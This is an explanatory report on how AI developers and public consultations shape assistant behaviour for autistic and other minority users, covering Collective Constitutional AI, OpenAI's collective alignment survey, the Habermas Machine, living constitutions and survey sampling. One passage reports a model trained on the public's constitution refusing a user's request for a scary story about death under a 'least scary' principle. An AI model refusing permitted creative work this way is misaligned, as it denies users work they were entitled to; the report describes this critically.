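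People who build AI products also make choices about communication, often without thinking of them as choices about values. In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) studied 16 researchers, designers and engineers in the United States who worked on human-like AI, including chatbots and robots. Two of the 16 were neurodivergent. Each participant completed two surveys and two interviews, the first about a recent project and the second about disability and diversity.

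In the second interview, the researchers described colleagues with traits common in autism or ADHD, without naming either condition. One colleague wore headphones at work. A participant who called this weird, but accepted it after learning that the headphones prevented sensory overload, counted as aware of neurodivergence but not accepting of it. This seems harsh on someone who changed their mind as soon as they heard the reason, though an autistic colleague might not want to explain the headphones to everyone.

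Twelve participants had not considered what neurodivergent users might need from their product, though many had thought about physical disabilities or users in other countries. One had added a screen reader for blind users but wasn't sure how neurodivergence would affect anyone's use of the tool. Others guessed at what neurodivergent users needed. One assumed that they needed a robot to motivate them, and another left out humour in case they misunderstood it. None of the participants who guessed had studied these users' needs.

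The researchers were especially interested in what human-like products teach people about normal communication. One participant found text-only conversation "overly robotic", although many autistic people prefer text because it is clearer and involves less social pressure. Another replaced a numerical scale with words because numbers felt unnatural. A third wanted a system to be "cute, perky, and friendly". People have long compared autistic people to robots. Designers who treat flat speech or a plain manner as a defect that makes a machine seem less human may reinforce the idea that people who communicate this way are less human too.

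Rizvi and colleagues write in their abstract that nearly all the participants had overlooked this effect, though the figure in their results is 12 of 16. When asked directly, most participants thought their work would not change how users or other developers saw human communication. They could be right, because the study didn't measure this. The researchers' case rests partly on experiments in which meeting diverse characters in video games reduced players' prejudice. Those experiments suggest that artificial characters can influence attitudes, but they don't show that chatbots make people less tolerant of autistic speech. The researchers have better evidence that developers influence one another. One participant had deliberately imitated ChatGPT's interface, and another had taken inspiration from the expressive bird in the language app Duolingo.

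The most common obstacle to making products more accessible was the employer's priorities, which six participants mentioned. Some also thought accessibility was someone else's job. One said their team worked on machine learning, not interfaces, and another left it to the product team. In an organisation like that, recruiting autistic testers would achieve little unless somebody had the responsibility and authority to act on their feedback.

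### How human an assistant should seem

Rizvi and colleagues cite several studies in which autistic people preferred less human-like robots and chatbots, while human-like ones made some other users more satisfied. If these findings hold, a developer who aims for the highest average satisfaction could make a product worse for autistic users. Some autistic people and several autistic organisations reject AI products altogether.

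The evidence for this preference is mixed. *Attitudes of Children with Autism towards Robots* (2018) found that autistic children preferred a robot to a person in several situations, but this doesn't show how human they wanted the robot to look. A review, *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*, describes a study in which 16 autistic adolescents chose among three robots. Eight chose one that looked like a plush toy, four chose the most mechanical one, which the experimenters had expected to be the most popular, and four chose the most human-like. Chance could easily produce that split among 16 people, but the result doesn't support the idea that autistic people generally want the least human-like option.

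The preference is not unique to autistic people. *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (2024) found that office workers favoured low to moderate human-likeness in chatbots for work and disliked very high levels. A plainer default might therefore suit many people, and a developer could offer it without asking users to disclose a diagnosis.

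"Human-like" also combines several qualities that people may want separately. The autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed generally liked direct, concrete advice, and some disliked wordy replies with little content. But one asked whether a cold reply came from an advice column for Spock, the unemotional *Star Trek* character, and another welcomed a few words of comfort. Someone may want an assistant that has no face, emojis or small talk but is still kind when they have had a bad day. If a single setting controlled how human the assistant seemed, that person would have to give up the kindness to get rid of the emojis.

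## Public consultations that wrote rules for AI models

Testing models can't settle whether an assistant should help someone mask or urge them to go to a bar, but developers can ask the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have each consulted about a thousand people and described their methods in enough detail to show what happened to uncommon views at each stage.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

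*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which members of the American public wrote principles for a chatbot. Researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that promotes public involvement in AI, recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools did not allow matching by race.

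To take part, people had to say that they had recently read about generative AI and had discussed it with friends or family in the past month. In pilots without these questions, many people had submitted nonsense. But the questions would also have excluded someone who used ChatGPT every day but rarely talked to family or friends, and people who find socialising exhausting are more likely than others to be in that position.

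Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They could not discuss the statements or ask what an author meant. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, and participants had to vote on about 30 before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

CIP's moderators cut the 1,127 statements to 275. They removed duplicates and statements they judged hateful, irrelevant, nonsensical or too badly phrased to understand. They rewrote some statements instead of deleting them. A moderator is probably more likely to misjudge a statement whose author communicates in an unusual way, and if the moderator removes it, voters can't correct the mistake because they never see the statement.

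The researchers later merged similar statements, so that ten statements about objectivity became four principles. Merging gives uncommon concerns more weight, because an idea that one person submitted can count as much as one that ten people submitted. Anthropic's staff debated whether to merge the statements, since keeping the duplicates would have reflected majority opinion better.

### Group-aware consensus

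The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. Polis first sorts participants by how they vote. It turns each person's votes into a position on a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike are close together, then divides the map into clusters. In this case it found two opinion groups, A and B. A statement's group-aware consensus is the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

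GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s).

Here P(agree | A, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group A agrees with statement s. If there are more groups, the formula multiplies their probabilities too. The score is 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if there is any group in which nobody agrees.

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which put the cutoff at 0.723. If the two groups agree with a statement equally often, it needs at least 85% agreement in each group to reach that score. The cutoff has no other justification, and it would have been higher if Anthropic's constitution had contained fewer ideas.

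Suppose that 95% of a large group and 30% of a small group agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285, so it fails because too few of the small group agree. If the small group makes up a tenth of the participants, 88.5% of all participants support the statement, which would be enough to win almost any ordinary vote.

Suppose that 3% of participants object to a statement telling the chatbot to encourage people to socialise. They vote like everyone else on most other subjects, so Polis has spread them evenly across the two groups. If 95% of the other participants agree with the statement, the rate of agreement in each group is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92, and the score is about 0.85. The statement passes, although every member of the minority rejected it. With the same support from everyone else, an evenly spread minority would have to exceed 10% of participants to block the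 statement.

The 3% would have more power if they belonged to one small opinion group. In a group containing a tenth of the participants, they would be 30% of the members. Agreement in that group would be 0.70 × 0.95, or 0.665, and the statement's score would fall to 0.63. The method therefore protects a minority that votes differently on many subjects, because Polis can detect it as a group. People who share one unusual need hardly affect the map, because it reflects the disagreements that explain the most variation in votes. The proportional veto core doesn't depend on sorting people into groups, but it gives 3% of voters very little power.

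The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. With four groups instead of two, the minority's objections would reduce the score to about 0.72, just below the cutoff. But other statements' scores would fall too, which would lower the cutoff.

Small groups also cast very few votes on each statement. If all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received about 139. A group making up 3% of participants would have cast about four of those, and autistic people probably made up less than 3%.

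*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The process is stricter than majority rule on subjects that divide the two opinion groups, because at least 72.3% of each group must agree. But the objection is correct for minorities that Polis doesn't detect.

### Which minority concerns survived

Participants submitted several statements asking that AI be accessible to disabled people, adapt to them and understand them. The researchers merged these into one principle. Anthropic's own constitution opposed discrimination but had no principle about accessibility.

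The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's 75 principles and the other with Anthropic's 58. They tested both on BBQ, a set of questions that leave out the information needed to answer them, so a biased model answers with a stereotype. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, with an especially large reduction for disability.

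Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the experiment, calls the overall difference in bias "clear but small". The disability principle may have caused part of it, but the public's constitution also stressed objectivity, and a model that more often answers that it can't tell who did something will do better on every dimension of BBQ. Anthropic also trained both models on the same practice requests, which it thinks was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those requests. A principle about disability has little effect on training if few of the requests involve disabled people.

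In March 2024 Anthropic reported that it had added a principle about disabled people, drawn from the consultation, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This is the clearest case of a public consultation improving a developer's rules for a minority. But it happened because the wider public agreed, so it doesn't show that consultation can protect a minority when the public disagrees.

One of the researchers' example statements was "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* contains no such principle. The last two of its 75 principles are to choose the response that is "most acceptable" and the one that "most respects human autonomy". Huang and colleagues don't explain the omission. One possible reason is that giving some people priority means giving others less, whereas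 making an assistant accessible seems to disadvantage nobody.

An example statement about respecting non-Western perspectives is also missing from the final list. Anthropic's own constitution, written by a small group of employees, offered more protection than the public's list in this respect, with four principles about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western backgrounds or less wealthy countries. The participants were all American adults, so most of the people those principles were meant to protect had no vote.

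Some of the public's principles could unintentionally disadvantage people with uncommon preferences. One is to choose the response that "most indicates a use of manners in every scenario", and another is to give clear and concise answers. The second would help someone who wants blunt comments on a draft report, but the first might disadvantage them. The researchers did not rank the principles, which left the choice between them to the model.

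Another principle is to choose the "least scary" response. When the researchers requested a very scary story about death, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one, but the model trained on the public's constitution refused. Most people probably don't want a chatbot to frighten them without warning, but because the principle is a general rule, it also overrode a request for a frightening story.

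The public's model also matched people's answers to opinion polls slightly less closely than the other model did. It scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial assistant, not one that shared their views. A developer therefore can't work out how autistic people want an assistant to behave just by asking them about their moral opinions.

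Nobody knows how disabled participants voted on the disability principle, or whether any of them proposed it. Huang and colleagues chose not to compare votes across demographic groups because they thought doing so would threaten participants' privacy and was not essential to the project. They also did not want to suggest that a group's participants spoke for everyone in it. These are good reasons not to use a small sample to declare what disabled Americans want. But without any comparison, the researchers could not tell whether a principle had passed despite objections from the people it affected most. They acknowledge that such an analysis could help ensure that marginalised people are adequately represented.

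### Communities that write their own rules

A minority too small to influence a national consultation could run its own. CIP's *Community Models* describes a follow-up project in which communities proposed principles, voted on them and used group-aware consensus to choose among them. In such a consultation, Polis looks for opinion groups within the community. If autistic people wrote a constitution this way, those who want encouragement to socialise and those who want to be left alone might form separate groups, and a principle would need support from both.

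When a user asks a question, the model compares it with the community's constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. The system does this without retraining the model.

One of the communities, the Second Life Project, consists of people returning to society after long prison sentences. Chatbots often advise people in distress to see a therapist, but therapists who work for parole departments can report what their clients say to parole agents. Under the group's constitution, the model should therefore consider how parole officers operate and recommend talking to a lawyer before any contact with them. CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed this need. The case illustrates the argument from knowledge, because advice that is safe for most people could send a former prisoner back to prison.

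However, community members seldom used the finished models. CIP found that people could usually get what they needed by giving an ordinary chatbot their own instructions. They also tended to agree on broad values such as fairness before identifying anything specific that a chatbot did badly. CIP recommends starting with failures the community has experienced.

It also concludes that collective rules matter most where individuals can't change the system, as in a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to treat first. By this reasoning, an office worker using a personal chatbot may need only a good standing instruction. But if the employer controls the assistant and has told it to promote team events, the workers need a say in the employer's instructions.

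### OpenAI's survey of particular cases

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge specific answers instead of proposing principles. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests that people might reasonably want answered differently. For each request, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking, in their native language if they preferred. They also wrote their own criteria for judging the answers.

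OpenAI generated three of the four answers to cover a realistic range of opinions, which reduces the risk that participants never see an answer they like. Judging cases also makes it harder to hide disagreement behind a word such as "respectful", which everyone can endorse while wanting different behaviour. Huang and colleagues recommend adding cases to their own method for a similar reason.

OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

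The average could be 80% even if the rules served one group badly. If nine tenths of participants agreed with the model 84.4% of the time and the other tenth only 40% of the time, the average would still be about 80%. The figure also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Model Spec. OpenAI says the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. If those preferences came mostly from neurotypical people, the model may have interpreted vague rules as most participants would, which would make the rules seem to suit the public better than they do.

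OpenAI used two methods to find possible changes. In the automated method, a model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

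OpenAI staff then decided which changes to adopt, taking into account safety policy, product plans and risks that participants had not considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. They were less willing to change rules with a high level of authority. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

Both methods looked for preferences that participants shared. A proposal that mattered greatly to 3% of participants would barely change the average agreement, so the automated method would be unlikely to select it. OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone", but it left the disagreements for later research. It suggested that future work could create several defaults for people with different values. Because it published the responses, other researchers can look for groups whose rankings consistently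 differ from the majority's.

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment. When it published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, it invited the public to comment on the document's values and trade-offs, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. An open invitation lets anyone respond, including an autistic person whom no survey company would have found, but it mainly attracts people with the time and confidence to write to a technology company. A survey can recruit people who would never volunteer.

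### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

In the two companies' consultations, participants never saw the final text and could not correct it. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, drafts a statement for a small group and revises it after the members criticize it. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion.

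Each member writes an opinion on a question. A language model uses the opinions to draft several group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and chooses the statement that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. The members then write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system uses these to produce new drafts and choose again.

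Suppose five colleagues want a rule for their workplace assistant. Three think it should encourage people to come to team events, and two think it should leave people alone. The draft "encourage attendance" beats "never raise the subject" by three votes to two. The two dissenters then write that evenings in a bar leave them unable to work the next day. In response, the model may write a new draft telling the assistant to mention events but to encourage only people who have said they want to socialise more. This draft can win if the other three like it at least as much as the old one.

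The dissenters would lose the vote, so their influence comes from explaining themselves. The majority can still reject every draft that accommodates them, so Chooi and colleagues warn that a slight majority could use this voting rule to choose an insult. The system also has to predict the dissenters' rankings correctly, and a reward model that has learned mostly from other people may do this badly for someone with unusual preferences.

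The DeepMind researchers tested the system on political and social questions with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those by human mediators. The researchers compared the wording of opinions, criticisms and statements, and found that successful statements included dissenters' points while respecting the majority's position. The system thus appears to accommodate minorities more than its voting rule requires, if the majority is willing to compromise.

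In an earlier project, DeepMind researchers used a system to generate statements from the opinions of only some members of a group, without telling anyone. The members they left out were more likely to disagree with the statements. This is some of the most direct evidence that inclusion matters, because those members did not know they had been left out and so could not have disagreed because they felt slighted.

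The finding may not apply to a constitution for millions of people. Each opinion makes up a fifth of the model's input in a group of five, but only a thousandth in a survey of a thousand, where leaving one out might change nothing. People may also agree with a statement because it is vague. Two colleagues who both accept "the assistant should support a healthy social life" could still want opposite advice in a specific situation.

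### Contested values in the companies' current rules

Anthropic and OpenAI employees wrote most of the rules that their models now follow, so how the models treat uncommon views depends largely on the rules about disagreement. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people with very different convictions. On contested questions, Claude should present the main views fairly, avoid loaded terms and generally keep its opinion to itself. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so even if some people won't like it.

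Under the constitution, Claude should also take seriously the views of people who would object to its conduct, help people on their own terms and be wary of making the world more uniform. These instructions favour minorities more than a rule to report opinions in proportion to their popularity would. But Claude has to imagine the people who would object, and it may do this badly when most of its training data about them was written by others.

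The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action. Each approach has a drawback for minorities. A specific rule can be wrong for an unusual person, but that person can point to it and ask for a change. A model that relies on good character can make an exception for a case nobody foresaw, but if its judgement is consistently poor for autistic users, there may be no particular sentence to correct.

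OpenAI says it does not want to train its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging morality for a vast number of people. The Model Spec's examples reflect this concern. In one, a user who asks for a tobacco company's business plan should get it without first having to justify the business ethically.

The October 2026 version organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, respect for people's ability to decide for themselves, and care. Infobae reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance. The company argues that a model's writing should suit each person's language, culture and individual characteristics, and that the model should learn these from the context and what the user says. Someone who likes plain, literal answers no longer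 has to overcome a long list of style rules written for everybody.

In March, OpenAI explained that a model may adjust its tone in response to hints, but that only an explicit request can override its objectivity, so that users can see when the substance of an answer has changed. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of users who have called themselves committed Democrats and ask about a Supreme Court decision. They should still get both sides' arguments unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view.

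Advice about drinks after work can fall on both sides of that line. If the assistant learns that a user is autistic and becomes gentler, only its style has changed, but if it also starts recommending that the user stay home, so has the substance of its advice. Another example in the new document suggests a reasonable approach. When comparing job offers, the model may use a preference the user has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. An assistant that followed this example would tell the office worker that it had assumed a loud bar would be tiring. That would address one of the main problems in the disclosure experiments, where users couldn't tell that a mention of autism had changed the advice they received.

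Commenting on the new version, thezvi regrets that OpenAI cut back guidance on kindness and love of humanity while describing the change as a removal of style rules, since these are more than matters of style. thezvi also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in hard cases. For neurodivergent users, the hard cases matter most, because nearly everyone can agree that an assistant should respect and care about people.

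### Constitutions that record disagreement

Both companies publish one official text, so a reader can't tell which sentences were controversial or who objected. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, November 2026) proposes that constitutions for national AI models should record such disagreements, with Denmark as the main example. Citizens would suggest provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide what to adopt.

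The committee would give every provision one of three labels. A provision is "settled" if discussion leaves no serious objection. It is "underdetermined" if the drafters deliberately leave a question open until someone uses the model, for instance because the answer depends on a country's laws. It is "contested" if people still disagree in good faith after discussion. For a contested provision, the constitution would print a main version and one or more minority versions with equal standing, and note who proposed each version and why.

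For example, the main version of a provision might read, "Encourage users to keep up contact with other people." A minority version might read, "Ask how much contact the user wants before encouraging more." The note could explain that a group of autistic adults proposed the minority version because unwanted encouragement had exhausted them. The committee would have to draft both versions itself, since a minority could lose the argument if its version were badly written.

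Beltoft and colleagues set three conditions for calling a provision contested. The disagreement must persist after people have the relevant information, concern values rather than facts, and be shared by a constituency, not just scattered individuals. Anyone who wants a provision labelled contested must show that it meets these conditions. This requirement would keep the document from filling up with personal complaints, but it favours groups that already have organisations representing them. However, a constituency need not share a diagnosis, and could be everyone who finds frequent social contact exhausting.

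The proposal settles commitments based on human rights from the start, which limits what intolerant minorities can achieve. A group that wanted the model to demean disabled people could not have its view printed as a legitimate alternative. Recording dissent also makes some kinds of unfairness easier to detect. If the same group's position appears as the minority version in edition after edition, outsiders can ask whether the process is biased against it.

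A printed dissent doesn't determine how the model behaves. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the model could describe the range of views, follow the main version while offering the minority version as an alternative setting, or refer the matter to a person. An alternative setting would let the office worker get advice based on the minority version, but only if they knew the setting existed.

Beltoft and colleagues also ask how much power participants would have. They cite Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", where consulting people without having to act on their answers counts as tokenism. Citizens who only send suggestions to the committee would be near that level, as were the participants in OpenAI's survey. Citizens with seats on the committee would have more power, although someone must still decide how many seats they get.

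The researchers simulated the process with 1,000 citizens and a 50-person committee that was half developers. Some citizens were malicious and proposed harmful provisions. The researchers' standard required at least 90% of the adopted provisions to be harmless in at least 95% of runs. The process met this standard until more than 55% of citizens were malicious.

This robustness follows largely from the assumption that all the developers are honest. A malicious committee member votes for a harmful provision 95% of the time, while an honest member does so by mistake 15% of the time. If 55% of citizens are malicious, they will hold about 14 of the 25 citizen seats. A harmful provision would then get about 19 votes on average (14 × 0.95 + 36 × 0.15), fewer than the 25 needed to pass. If developers held only a quarter of the seats and at least three quarters of citizens were malicious, almost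 none of the adopted provisions would typically be harmless.

The simulation also assumes that every provision is either harmful or not, and that honest members usually know which. A provision encouraging social contact may help one person and harm another, and honest developers can still share the majority's blind spots. More developer seats would protect the constitution from malicious citizens but make it harder for a minority to correct the developers.

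The results on delay are probably more relevant to small groups. The committee could handle only 20 items per round, and new proposals waited in the same queue as claims that a provision was contested. Even with no malicious citizens, it approved only 82% of the genuine claims of disagreement, and about 465 items were still waiting at the end. When malicious citizens flooded the process with false claims, its average approval rate for genuine claims fell to 46%. The researchers attribute most of that drop to the queue rather than to bad judgement, so a minority's sound objection could fail because the committee never reviewed it.

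## Who can speak for a minority

A committee can only consider an objection if somebody raises it. Anthropic and OpenAI each consulted about a thousand people, a sample that contains few members of any small group. To learn what autistic people want, a developer can recruit more of them, or ask relatives, organisations or a language model. All of these sources have some claim to represent autistic people, though none can represent every autistic person.

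### Twenty people in a thousand

If 2% of adults are autistic, a representative sample of 1,000 people holds about 20. Suppose a developer asks those 20 whether an assistant should encourage people to go for drinks after work, and ten say yes. When a share p of n people give an answer, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With p at 0.5 and n at 20, this comes to 0.22, or 22 percentage points. The true share among autistic adults could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%, so the developer can't tell whether most of them like or dislike the rule. If the whole sample split evenly, its margin would be only 3 points. Reducing the margin for autistic adults to 5 points would take about 384 of them, and a developer sampling the general public would have to recruit about 19,000 people to find that many.

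Nobody knows exactly how many adults are autistic. In *Estimated Number of Adults Living with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put the figure at 2.21% for 2017, about 5.4 million people, but the country had no system for tracking autism in adults. The magazine Practice Nurse reported a much lower estimate of 0.8% from a long-running English survey. NHS England withdrew the survey's autism chapter in May 2026. The replacement, *Autism spectrum disorder*, describes problems with the use of a diagnostic test and warns against calculating prevalence from the data. If 0.8% were right, the sample of 1,000 would contain eight autistic people, and the margin of error would be about 35 points.

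Many autistic adults have no diagnosis. *Diagnosis of common health conditions among autistic adults in the UK* found an autism diagnosis in only 0.23% of about 9.5 million patients' records, and suggests that the true rate of autism could be ten times higher. A developer who counted only diagnosed people might find two or three autistic people in a sample of 1,000.

### Recruiting more people from a small group

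Survey researchers deal with small groups by oversampling, which means recruiting more of their members than a representative sample would contain. They then reweight the answers so that the extra members don't distort the overall result. NHS England did this with deprived areas in the same survey.

Suppose the developer recruits 400 autistic people instead of 20, along with 980 non-autistic people. The margin of error for the autistic group falls to about 5 points. Now suppose that 75% of the autistic group and 30% of the others want the assistant to ask before it encourages anyone to socialise. If every answer counted equally, support would be 43%, because autistic people make up 29% of this sample. To correct for their overrepresentation, the developer counts each autistic person's answer as one twentieth. Support then falls to 31%, which is the best estimate for the whole public.

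Oversampling therefore gives the developer better information about a minority without giving the minority more votes. It helps only if the developer looks at the group's answers separately and is willing to act on them. A developer could also leave some of the extra weight in place for questions that mainly affect autistic people, but would have to justify that choice publicly.

To oversample autistic people, a developer has to find out who is autistic, and people may not want a software company to know. According to Accessibility Standards Canada's national standard, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), data about disabled people is often distinctive enough to identify them. An autistic woman in her sixties who lives in a small town and uses a wheelchair could be recognisable from those facts alone. Under the standard, organisations are to report a system's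 performance separately for disabled people and also make sure that nobody can be re-identified, which is harder to do when the group is small.

Recruiting through diagnosis also produces a skewed sample. In the UK records, about three quarters of the diagnosed adults were men, and most were between 18 and 24 when they entered the dataset. About 29% also had a diagnosed intellectual disability. *Estimating life expectancy and years of life lost for autistic people* cites research suggesting that only about one autistic person in ten has a moderate or worse learning disability (the British term for intellectual disability). The 29% includes milder disabilities, which explains part of the gap, but doctors probably also diagnose people with greater needs more often. According to *Personality disorder diagnoses in UK Autistic people*, undiagnosed people may have less difficulty communicating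 and are more likely to live independently.

The alternative is to let people identify themselves. *Characteristics and primary care experiences of people who self-report as autistic* did this with a random sample of patients in England. Self-identification includes people who never got a diagnosis and some who are mistaken about being autistic. For a rule about after-work drinks, the developer could avoid the problem by asking everyone whether loud rooms exhaust them, since that determines whether the advice is good.

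A small margin of error doesn't make a sample representative, because the formula covers only the error that comes from picking people at random. If all 400 autistic participants came from one charity's mailing list, the 5-point margin would describe only how well they represent the people on that list.

### People whom consultations exclude

Screening rules and time limits can keep some people's views from being counted. Anthropic's 2023 consultation turned away anyone who had not recently discussed AI with friends or family, and OpenAI's participants all had to read English. Online survey and labelling work often has a time limit, and companies may discard unusually slow answers. Someone who rereads each question to work out its literal meaning may run out of time, or software may remove their careful answers as suspicious. A developer can pay by the hour, drop the time limit, and keep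 slow answers in a separate file to see whether they differ from the rest.

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cripping AI*, argue that such barriers reflect a narrow idea of intelligence. (The title uses a slur that some disabled activists have reclaimed.) They cite critics who say AI research treats fluent English as a sign of intelligence and overlooks people who communicate through gaze, gesture or movement. Developers also tend to take non-disabled people's judgements as the correct answers. For example, some researchers test sign language systems against hearing interpreters rather than deaf signers. A company that asks non-autistic raters whether advice suits an autistic user does much the same.

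Tang and colleagues add that disabled people often take part in AI development only by supplying training data or commenting on a nearly finished product. They have little influence over what data developers collect or how developers interpret it.

People who don't speak need different kinds of help to take part. Some write fluently on a tablet, so a text consultation with no time limit would suit them. Others understand speech but can't write, and could listen to two recorded replies and point to the one they prefer. A draft principle about "genuine connection" would mean little to many people with severe intellectual disabilities, but a researcher could leave two versions of a talking device in someone's room and record which one the person goes back to. Swapping the devices' positions the next day would show whether the person was choosing the device or its place in the room.

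A relative or carer can help interpret these responses, as in the trusteeship that Silvers and Francis propose. But the helper's opinion may replace the person's, as happened with facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm over a keyboard. When researchers in the 1990s showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures, the typed answers described what the helper had seen. Most helpers did not realise that they were writing the messages. A developer can guard against this by hiding the options from the helper while the person chooses, then asking for the helper's own view and recording it separately.

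All this takes far longer than an online survey, and a developer may manage it with only a dozen people. They are too few to show how common a preference is, but they can still reveal that a device frightens someone, which may be reason enough to change it.

### Language models as stand-ins

A language model can produce a thousand answers "as an autistic person" in minutes, and the developer doesn't have to schedule breaks or answer participants' questions about how the company will use their data. This is tempting for a developer who has struggled to recruit 20 people.

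*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. For some groups, the models' answers were closer to what outsiders imagined a member would say than to what members said. The models' answers also varied less than people's did. The researchers trace the first problem to training text, which rarely records who wrote it, so models learn about a group from outsiders who discuss it as well as from its members. The answers vary less because training rewards likely answers, and a group's less typical members give unlikely ones.

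There is less direct evidence about autism. Rizvi and colleagues found that telling models to answer as an autistic person did not bring their labels closer to people's, and that small models wrote poorly in an autistic voice. Today's best models are much more capable than those and may predict a group's average answer well, but a developer also needs to know where members of the group disagree. Autistic interviewees disagreed sharply about whether cautious advice was kind or insulting, and a simulated panel that settled on one reaction would have hidden that.

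A simulated sample also makes the margin of error meaningless. If a model assumes that 74% of autistic people would rather stay home, about 74% of 10,000 simulated people will give that answer. The margin of error will be less than one point, but it will show only how precisely the sample measures the model's assumption. The check is also circular when a company uses the same model to give advice and to simulate the people who judge it. In the disclosure experiment, models advised autistic users far more often than other users to decline invitations. A panel simulated by one of those models might well approve of the advice, because the same assumptions would have shaped both.

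To test a simulation, a developer would have to compare its answers, and how widely they vary, with real people's answers that the model had no access to. This means recruiting the people the simulation was supposed to replace. A model that passed could help with early drafts, for example by predicting which of fifty proposed rules autistic people are most likely to dispute, so the developer can ask them about those rules first. Simulated voters are also reasonable for testing how a voting rule behaves, as Chooi and colleagues did, because the result doesn't depend on what any real group believes. But a model can't describe an experience that nobody has written about, and simulated approval doesn't make a rule legitimate to the people who must live with it.

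### Parents, charities and self-advocates

Organisations are the most common representatives of autistic people, and they have argued for decades about which of them is entitled to that role. Families of autistic children founded many of the early organisations, which often described autism as an illness to treat or cure. In the 1990s autistic people began to form self-advocacy organisations, which hold that autistic people should lead decisions about autism.

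Some parents of children with severe disabilities say that these organisations don't represent their children either. For example, leading self-advocacy groups opposed a proposal to subsidise tracking devices for autistic children who wander off, while parents insisted that the devices could keep children safe. Each side could point to autistic people whose interests the other had neglected.

Akbulut and Bird (2025), in *Who Tweets for the autistic community?*, looked for evidence in the language each side uses. In 2022 they collected roughly 1.7 million tweets from accounts that they classed as 134 self-advocacy groups, 137 other autism organisations, about 10,700 autistic people and about 10,800 parents. They used another 5.1 million tweets only to train the software on how people on Twitter use words in general.

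The software turned each word into a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. If charities write "autism" near "treatment" and autistic people write it near "identity", the word gets different numbers for each group. The researchers measured how similarly each pair of groups used the same words. They conclude that self-advocacy groups' language was closer to autistic people's than to parents', and that the other organisations' language was closer to parents'.

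Their test supports a weaker conclusion. Let S stand for self-advocacy groups, C for the other organisations (many of them charities), A for autistic people and P for parents, so that SA is the similarity between self-advocacy groups and autistic people. The researchers tested whether

(SA − SP) − (CA − CP)

was above zero. It was, in every version of the analysis. But suppose SA is 0.60, SP is 0.50, CA is 0.55 and CP is 0.50. The result is 0.05, which is above zero even though the charities' language is closer to autistic people's than to parents'. The test shows that self-advocacy groups lean further towards autistic people than other organisations do, and it can't show which side the other organisations are on.

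The paper presents a second test for the charities. *Who Tweets for the autistic community?* (2025), a summary by CRAE, an autism research centre at University College London, calls the second test's outcome "a parallel result". But the second formula is the first one rearranged, so both tests gave exactly the same average, 0.0147 standard deviations.

That difference is also tiny. Akbulut and Bird report an effect size of 6.2, which would normally be enormous, but it compares the real data with randomly shuffled data. It shows that the pattern is very unlikely to be chance, not that the organisations differ much. Similar language doesn't prove similar opinions either, since supporters and opponents of tracking devices use many of the same words.

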